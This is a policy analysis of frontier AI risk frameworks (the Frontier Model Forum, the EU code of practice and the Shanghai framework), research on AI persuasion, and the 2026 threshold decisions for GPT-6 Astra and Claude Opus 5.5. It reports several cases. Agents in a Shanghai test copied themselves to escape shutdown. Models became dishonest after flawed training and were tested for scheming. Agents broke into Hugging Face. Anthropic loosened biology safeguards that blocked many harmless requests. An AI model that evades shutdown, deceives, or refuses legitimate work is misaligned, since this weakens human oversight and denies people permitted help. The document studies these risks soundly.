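J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen argues that the incident shows voluntary industry initiatives can't replace government oversight. The case partly supports him. The public learned the details because OpenAI chose to release them, under pressure from other AI executives who wanted more disclosure. METR has proposed independent investigations of such incidents that would look for root causes and check whether the developer's planned fixes address them. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and narrower ones to provide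 basic facts sooner.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that would also set rules for reporting incidents. They first wanted it to have federal oversight, but according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the partnership with the government stalled in the Trump administration. Unless it resumes, the companies will again decide for themselves what to tell outsiders about their failures.

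## The European and Shanghai risk taxonomies

The companies in the Frontier Model Forum wrote a list of extreme risks. In July 2025, a month after the Forum's report, two more lists were published, one by a team of experts appointed by the European Commission and the other by a Shanghai research laboratory working with a Beijing safety organisation. All three lists cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. The European and Chinese lists also include the manipulation of people's beliefs, which is not one of the Forum's three domains.

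### Who wrote the European code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models pose a "systemic risk". Such a risk comes with the most advanced abilities, has a significant impact on the European market and can spread widely. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses one. It describes the duties only in general terms, so a separate code of practice gives companies a detailed way to meet them. The European Commission calls the code a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts.

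*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the part of the code that covers extreme risks. Nine chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, who also led the International AI Safety Report, and Marta Ziosi, whose comparison of company frameworks with general risk standards found that companies seldom justify their thresholds.

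Developers commented on the drafts but, unlike with the Forum's text, did not have the final say. The chairs' statement, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, describes nine months of work and several rounds of drafting, with feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts. It mentions "difficult trade-offs" but doesn't list them, so readers can't tell which passages a company asked for.

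### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The code names four "specified systemic risks". A company that signs must assess all of them for each model the rules cover:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents
- **Loss of control:** "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"
- **Cyber offence:** enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including on critical infrastructure
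- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether the target is the wider public or a few people with important decisions to make

The first three are close to the Forum's domains. For weapons and cyberattacks, the code describes the same two pathways that the Forum uses in biology: lower barriers to entry and greater harm.

Signatories must also look for other risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include public mental health, discrimination, the environment and the concentration of power. The concentration of power is one of the risks that the Forum's list omits. But the company decides whether such a risk is systemic and whether it comes from the model, so this part of the code is much easier to satisfy with a short, cursory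 assessment.

The two lists differ partly because they use different criteria for including a risk. The Forum looks for harms that happen too fast, or are too hard to reverse, for a developer to count on having time to react. In the code, speed and irreversibility are only two of six characteristics that strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic. A slow harm can qualify under the code if it is specific to the most advanced abilities, affects the European market significantly and can spread at scale, which makes manipulation much easier to include.

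### How the code treats scenarios

The code requires "appropriate" scenarios for every risk a company identifies, but lets the company decide how many to include and how detailed they should be. It defines a scenario as one in which a systemic risk from a model might materialise. The company doesn't have to specify an attacker, a target or a method, so even "AI could help terrorists" might count.

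Next, the company must use the scenarios to model how the harm could happen, with methods that are at least "state of the art". The drafters call this "risk modelling" rather than threat modelling because the latter term has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. A label such as "moderate" is enough, and a numerical range is optional.

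For each of the four specified risks, the company must also define tiers similar to capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. A signatory therefore has to find some way to measure manipulation because it is one of the four risks, whereas under its own framework OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can measure it.

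If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before proceeding. That may mean restricting the model, keeping it off the market or recalling it. As in a voluntary framework, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must justify them and include a safety margin. It must give the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of approving it, and a report on each model before release. The public gets at most a summary. Officials can therefore question reasoning that a Forum member would otherwise share only with people it had chosen.

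### Signatures and enforcement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025, so five of the Forum's six members accepted a list that includes manipulation. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come from the Act, not the code, so Meta's refusal to sign the code doesn't exempt it. For companies that do sign, the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

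How much the powers matter will depend on who is available to use them. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. A regulator with fewer experts than the companies it supervises could check that a threat model exists but might be unable to judge its quality.

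### The Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation. Unlike the European code, the framework comes with a series of published tests by the laboratory.

Its analysis of a threat has three parts. The deployment environment is where the model operates and what it can reach. The threat source is whoever or whatever would cause the harm. The enabling capability is what the model would need to be able to do. In the earlier example of ransomware in a hospital, the environment would be an AI agent with access to the hospital's network, the source would be the criminal group, and the capability would be spreading from one computer to more important ones. Without the network access, the same model would be much less dangerous. A capability threshold covers only the enabling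 capability, and developers usually consider the environment and the source later, when they decide how to release the model.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* identifies the threat source in misuse as outside attackers and in loss of control as the model itself. Analysts could therefore use the same three parts to describe the Hugging Face intrusion, which had no malicious user and so fitted the Forum's misuse methods badly.

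The framework then draws two lines. A red line is an outcome that the authors consider unacceptable, and a yellow line is a concrete threat scenario that could lead to it. Together they create three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer needs stronger protections and should control deployment.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

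The laboratory tests seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research and development, self-replication, and collusion. Scheming means a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Collusion means several AI agents work together, for example to defraud people.

### What the laboratory found

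The July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covered 18 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Only some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or scheming. The clearest warning was for persuasion, where most models shifted people's opinions effectively enough to land in the yellow zone. The laboratory did not assign a zone for collusion because it could not judge it from a model's abilities alone.

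For biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and said they would need detailed threat modelling to claim more. The framework defines a yellow line by a threat scenario, so without a detailed scenario they had no reliable way to match test scores to a zone. The Forum's biological work has a similar gap between scenarios and tests.

The laboratory published version 1.5 in February 2026, using newer models for most of its tests. It covered five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and biology/chemistry. The second omission is more unfortunate because the first assessment of that area was so uncertain.

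For cyber offence, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tested models in 32 simulated environments of four kinds: a single vulnerable machine, vulnerable machines mixed with safe ones, a chain of machines that the agent had to break into in order, and machines behind a working firewall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, 0.335 out of 1. It scored 0.59 on single machines but only 0.133 on chains, and no model completed the most complex attack chain. The researchers write that no model got past a firewall, but their table gives three models a score of 0.333, which would normally mean success on one of the three firewall tasks.

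The researchers concluded that the threat from advanced autonomous attacks was still low, but that conclusion was soon outdated. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, though the two tests are too different to compare directly.

In both persuasion experiments, the targets were other AI models, which the researchers describe as biased towards compliance. Models shifted their target's opinion in the intended direction in 82% to 99% of attempts in one experiment, and successfully manipulated a vote in 65% to 94% in the other. Because of the targets' bias, these rates may reflect how easily a chatbot gives in as much as how persuasive its opponent was. Shanghai AI Lab's online summary, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, presents the rates as a sign of the potential for "large-scale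 opinion influence" without specifying that the targets were models.

The laboratory also trained two small models to resist persuasion, which reduced the average shift in their opinions by 62% and 49%. Such training could protect an AI agent that makes decisions for someone, but it wouldn't protect people from being persuaded themselves.

The self-replication test put an agent in charge of a service while an automated process kept shutting down the copies that ran it. The agent could escape the shutdowns by setting up a separate copy elsewhere. Of the 21 model variants tested, 14 never managed this, while one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70% of attempts. The researchers describe this as behaviour under a threat to the agent's survival. However, they had told the agents to keep the service available and to take "appropriate measures", so an agent that copied itself may have been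 following instructions. The result is therefore stronger evidence that some models are able to replicate than that they are motivated to survive. The variants tested were from the 2025 set, so the results provide little evidence about newer models.

In tests of deception, the researchers found that a model became dishonest about unrelated subjects when only 1% to 5% of its training data was flawed. The laboratory acknowledges that in some areas it has no comprehensive studies of human uplift and relies on benchmarks instead. It also says it may not have elicited its models' full capabilities.

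### Where the three lists agree

| Subject | Frontier Model Forum | European code | Shanghai framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The same four, including accidents | Tests cover only biological and chemical |
| Cyberattacks | Advanced cyberattacks | Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | Cyber offence |
| AI acting against human intentions | One domain, which also covers automated AI research | Loss of control, which also covers AI systems that improve themselves | Three areas: deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication |
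| Manipulation of people | Not a domain | Harmful manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation |
| AI agents working together | Not a domain | A possible source of risk, but not a specified risk | Collusion |

Weapons and cyberattacks appear on every list, whether a company, a regulator's experts or a Chinese laboratory wrote it, but the three groups did not reach this agreement independently. The Shanghai researchers cite the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google when they introduce the idea of frontier risks, and the European drafters considered existing international approaches and feedback from developers. If the companies had started with a different list, the others might look different too.

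The groups also agree that a model could cause serious harm without an attacker, but they divide this risk differently. The laboratory's three areas are easier to turn into separate tests than the Forum's single domain. The groups disagree more fundamentally about manipulation, because they differ on whether it belongs on the list. Some of the Forum's members also disagree about this.

### The case for leaving manipulation out

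OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and chose to rely on its terms of service instead. There is a reasonable argument that a threshold that stops a release is a blunt response to this kind of harm. Persuasion is a normal part of politics, charity and public health, and a model that explains vaccines well will probably also argue well for a bad cause. A single persuasive paragraph does not kill anyone, and swaying an electorate is slow, so a developer has a chance to notice a campaign and close the accounts behind it.

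Google reached the opposite conclusion. In September 2025, Flynn and colleagues announced that its framework would include a threshold for harmful manipulation, covering models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. Google thus treats manipulation like the other misuse risks, as a specific ability that leads to a specific kind of harm. Most persuasion falls outside this definition. The European code similarly limits manipulation to the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour.

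### AI against champion debaters

When OpenAI made its decision, nobody had established whether AI could out-argue skilled people who were trying hard to win. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that first appeared in June, provides much better evidence from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those of a control group that chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics,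 were paid to research them, and could win up to £1,000.

The AI models were still more persuasive. Debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them 4.6 points further. The models beat the canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary people by 8.2. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. The debaters improved by about one point, which could easily be chance.

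The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its average reply was 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly couldn't tell when a persuader was making things up.

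A separate experiment tested behaviour by letting participants donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with the AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. Participants were giving away money they had only just received, so the same difference might not hold for someone's savings.

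The effects faded, however. When the researchers contacted participants from the opinion experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

### Does manipulation meet the Forum's tests?

The new evidence settles part of the argument. OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable, and Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that persuasive ability is. They compared models with strong human alternatives, which comes closer to measuring marginal risk than most biological tests have. If a signatory of the European code had set its only tier at "more persuasive than a professional canvasser", the leading models would already have passed it, and the company would need a higher one.

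Scale is harder to judge. A million conversations of 14 minutes, the typical length in the opinion experiments, would take about 233,000 hours. That is a year's work for around 130 people, so a government or a rich campaign could already manage it without AI. A small group couldn't, because it lacks the skilled labour that a model would supply. But either would still have to get a million people to spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a stranger, which the participants in the experiments were paid to do. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

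The fading effect supports OpenAI's view that persuasion is neither sudden nor permanent, but it is less reassuring when a decision has a deadline. A campaign in the last week before an election would need the effect to last only until people voted. Similarly, persuading an official who has to approve or reject something by Friday would require the effect to last only until then. The European code explicitly includes high-stakes decision-makers, but the experiments tested only online volunteers, so nobody knows how well a minister or a general would resist persuasion.

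This evidence does not prove that a model could cause harm on the scale of the Forum's other domains. The AI in the opinion experiments mostly supplied information, and accurate information can leave people better informed. The evidence justifies testing for manipulation before a release, but it is too weak to establish when a developer should withhold a model.

Leaving the subject to the companies also means relying on them to list risks that they create themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could flow to the developers of persuasive models, who can decide which positions their models will argue for. A company's terms of service don't restrict this, because they apply only to its customers. An industry list is most likely to miss this sort of risk, and an outside regulator has a better reason to look for it.

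The available safeguards also have drawbacks. Terms of service do little about a covert campaign that goes unnoticed, and nothing about an open-weight model running on someone else's computers. The experiments suggest a more direct measure, making a model answer political questions briefly and slowly. This removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters, but it would make the model worse at explaining a policy to someone who wanted to understand it.

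## How thresholds shaped two model releases in 2026

A threshold affects a model's release only through the developer's own framework. The Frontier Model Forum has described the wording its members share, but each member sets its own thresholds and has its staff decide whether a model has reached them. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, its highest level for cyberattacks. That same month, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, but not the one for novel weapons, CB-2.

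In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that a model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of rare experts, whose scarcity is the main limit on developing novel weapons. All three thresholds resemble ideas the Forum found in its members' frameworks, but none matches exactly.

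| Company threshold | Closest idea in the Forum's documents | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level for cyber | A model that can carry out an attack from beginning to end without human help | OpenAI asks for more: zero-day exploits across many hardened critical systems, or new strategies against hardened targets |
| Anthropic's CB-1 | A model that significantly helps people with limited expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat | Anthropic includes chemical weapons, and its short definition mentions making a weapon but not deploying it |
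| Anthropic's CB-2 | A model that helps skilled people develop something worse than they could alone | The model must replace rare experts, not just help them |

The Forum based its common wording on the companies' frameworks, so the resemblance doesn't show that the Forum influenced either decision. In the Astra system card, OpenAI cites the Forum only on information hazards, to explain why it keeps its detailed biological scenarios private.

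### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of test results. OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model two days later.

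OpenAI had changed its tests since its first High-rated cyber model in February, retiring its internal capture-the-flag exercises because they had become too easy. One replacement, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

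The most direct evidence came from OpenAI's security experts, who asked Astra to compromise a widely used browser and a hardened operating system. The experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to try the public version, which it broke into after 12 more hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

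These impressive results don't by themselves settle whether the model meets the Critical threshold. One route to Critical requires zero-day exploits of all severity levels in "many" hardened systems. OpenAI doesn't define "many", and its experts reported on two targets. The company's plain-language explanation of the finding also omits the severity condition. OpenAI had to judge whether two successes and a set of benchmark scores were enough, and it chose the more cautious answer.

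Taken alone, the results from Irregular, the outside company that tested Astra's hacking abilities, could reasonably have supported keeping Astra at the lower rating of High. Irregular's main test used real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. It also broke into a browser in this test, but Irregular had switched off a protection that a real attacker would also have had to defeat. OpenAI's decision later gained some outside support from the AI Security Institute's December results, in which Astra defeated a hardened network in every completed run.

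OpenAI's threat model for cyber misuse contains three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. For each, OpenAI considers whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. These criteria are better than the threshold, which doesn't include cost. However, OpenAI reports its results by test and not by scenario, so a reader can't tell how much Astra would help someone carry out any of the three.

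### What OpenAI paused

In July, agents running on OpenAI models other than Astra broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause included some of Astra's training. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August.

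The threshold had a narrower effect. From 7 August, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, such as stronger isolation from the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that "a significant number" of these workloads were still on hold on 18 August. The company moved safety research to systems that met the requirements first, and extended its monitoring of tool use from training and tests to every use of Astra. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

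The threshold therefore did not cause the whole slowdown, much of which followed an accident that did not involve Astra. But the threshold did bring forward protections that a company might otherwise have left until release, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also applies the Critical level during development. OpenAI also acted on a suspicion, 25 days before it was confirmed.

This rule still has a weakness because OpenAI could apply the extra protections only after its tests had revealed the ability, which Astra may have had for some time. A model that improves quickly between tests can spend days or weeks under safeguards designed for a weaker model.

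### Who could use the strongest cyber functions

OpenAI released Astra widely but withheld much of its hacking ability from ordinary users. A small group of testers got access to advanced cyber functions first. Vetted defenders were to get access later through Daybreak Blue, a trusted-access programme in which individuals must verify their identity and use extra account security.

OpenAI reports that with ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks on a client's systems, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even vetted users got full help with only 3.5% of a set of more advanced requests.

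For everyone else, OpenAI combined refusal training with classifiers, account monitoring and stricter limits on suspicious users. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI's automated attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. A separate monitor checks for harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative, a danger that the Forum's misuse documents mostly leave out. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate users during long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

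OpenAI did not mention loosening these limits in its updates to the system card up to 29 September. On 22 September it released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it rated High for both cyber and biological risks. It gave them the safeguards from the GPT-5.6 models, so the stricter package did not cover the whole GPT-6 family. A week later it introduced "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. By December the AI Security Institute had tested a successor to Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra.

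### Why Opus 5.5 did not reach CB-2

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The company's evidence on novel weapons came mostly from comparing the model with Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can access directly. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the two models differed only modestly across the company's chemical and biological tests. Opus 5.5 also had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses limit a model's ability to stand in for a scarce expert.

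This is the relative assessment that the Forum recommends as a first step because it uses few resources. It is reasonable here because the models are so similar, but the result can be no more certain than the earlier finding it relies on. Anthropic had placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR independently reviewed the public evidence for that finding and noted that Anthropic relied on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such evaluations suit the question of whether a model could replace experts, but they are hard to repeat for every new model, which makes comparison with an old result more tempting.

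Anthropic had also changed the wording of CB-2 earlier in the year. The previous version concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the threshold now, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording fits the threat model better because it specifies that the bottleneck is a shortage of a few kinds of expert.

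But the new wording also seems harder to meet, because a model could save a competent team months of work without being able to replace its best scientist. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and still placed it below CB-2. Under the older wording, that description would have been a strong argument for placing the model above the threshold. Readers can't tell whether the change affected any model's rating unless Anthropic publishes its assessment against both versions.

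### One threshold and several levels of protection

Anthropic applied different safeguards to models it treated as CB-1. It released Claude Opus 5 with lighter restrictions than its successor, Opus 5.5, which received the expanded biological safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic's most capable models for general use. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* attributes the stricter treatment to abilities in biology and cybersecurity comparable to those of Mythos 5.1. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a later CB-1 model, received the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

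Anthropic was therefore distinguishing between models that its threshold treats alike. This is sensible, since a model just above CB-1 and one just below CB-2 are not equally dangerous. But it also means that readers can infer little from a model's official level about how well Anthropic protects it. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi asked why Fable needed its strong biological classifiers if Opus 5 did not. Anthropic had pointed to weaknesses in how Opus 5 worked, such as misjudging the scope of a task, but the definition of CB-1 does not include differences of that kind.

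Safeguards can also change while the threshold stays the same. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic changed the model's safeguards in August to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. Anthropic kept its restrictions on dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology. Organisations whose research the safeguards obstruct can apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program, which resembles OpenAI's trusted access for biologists.

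In cybersecurity, Anthropic imposed strong restrictions without announcing that Opus 5.5 had crossed a threshold. It saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive abilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8 and has temporarily widened the safety margin of its classifiers. One test result supports this caution, since Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without those extra protections, refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

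OpenAI and Anthropic both ended up limiting the cyber help that ordinary users get, while verified defenders can get more. OpenAI justified this with a formal finding of Critical, and Anthropic with a general judgement about the model's abilities.

### Where the tests ran out

OpenAI also assessed Astra for biological risk, where the link between its threat model and its tests is clearest. Like the Forum, OpenAI separates novices from experts. It assumes that practical laboratory skill is one of the main bottlenecks for novices, so it chose four tests about troubleshooting experiments.

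Astra passed the warning level on three of the four, and OpenAI rated it High as a precaution. On one of those three, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the warning level of 80%, but it had refused many of them. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. This is a cautious way to treat missing evidence, though it means a model could reach the warning level partly by declining to answer.

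The tests for experts cover much less of the threat model. OpenAI lists five bottlenecks to making a novel weapon: creative ideas, novel design, laboratory help, operational help and laboratory automation. All four of its current tests for experts concern design and require the model to predict the results of biological experiments. Astra stayed below the warning level on each. OpenAI admits that setting the warning levels is difficult, and for three of the tests it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The results are decent evidence that Astra is not yet an exceptional biological designer. They provide little evidence about the other four bottlenecks, which OpenAI had to judge by other means.

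### What outsiders could check

OpenAI gave outsiders more to examine, and published results from Irregular on cyber abilities and from SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit, on biology. SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biological requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99% for Sol. Four private companies also searched for jailbreaks, and none found one that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

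OpenAI's own staff ran the browser and operating-system tests that contributed most to the Critical rating. The company withheld the names of the products because the flaws might still be unpatched. The products' makers can confirm that the flaws are real, but not that Astra found them without help. OpenAI also kept private the full safeguards report that informed the decision to release. An internal group of OpenAI leaders made the recommendation, and the company's leadership decided.

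Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators that tested the model before release, Frontier Design and METR. In the system card's summary, Anthropic cites external testing to support its finding on automated AI research, but not its finding on novel weapons. For novel weapons, the public therefore has only Anthropic's description of the model's weaknesses and its opinion that they were disqualifying. An outside specialist would need the detailed results to argue against that opinion.

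In July, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) independently compared safeguards on models from four leading developers, including Forum members, and reported a more than hundredfold difference in their strength.

### What a threshold commits a company to

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version also puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a particular threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card.

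One serious argument for the change is that a pause achieves little if a less careful rival releases a model with the same ability a month later. An overall assessment can also include factors that a single threshold misses, such as the differences between the CB-1 models.

Under the revised policy, the pledge no longer applies when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to take risks. Astra and Opus 5.5 came out 19 days apart, so it isn't clear that either developer could have claimed a significant lead. If Anthropic had decided that Opus 5.5 was CB-2 and that its safeguards were inadequate, the policy might not have required a pause. Nobody has seen how Anthropic would act in that situation, because it has not reported that any of these models crossed CB-2.

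OpenAI's delay shows that a company can slow down in a close race. But the delay lasted only weeks, and it ended when OpenAI judged that its own safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard that its framework leaves the company to judge for itself. OpenAI can also change the framework. On 18 August, 11 days after warning that Astra might have reached the framework's highest level, it announced that it would revise the document.
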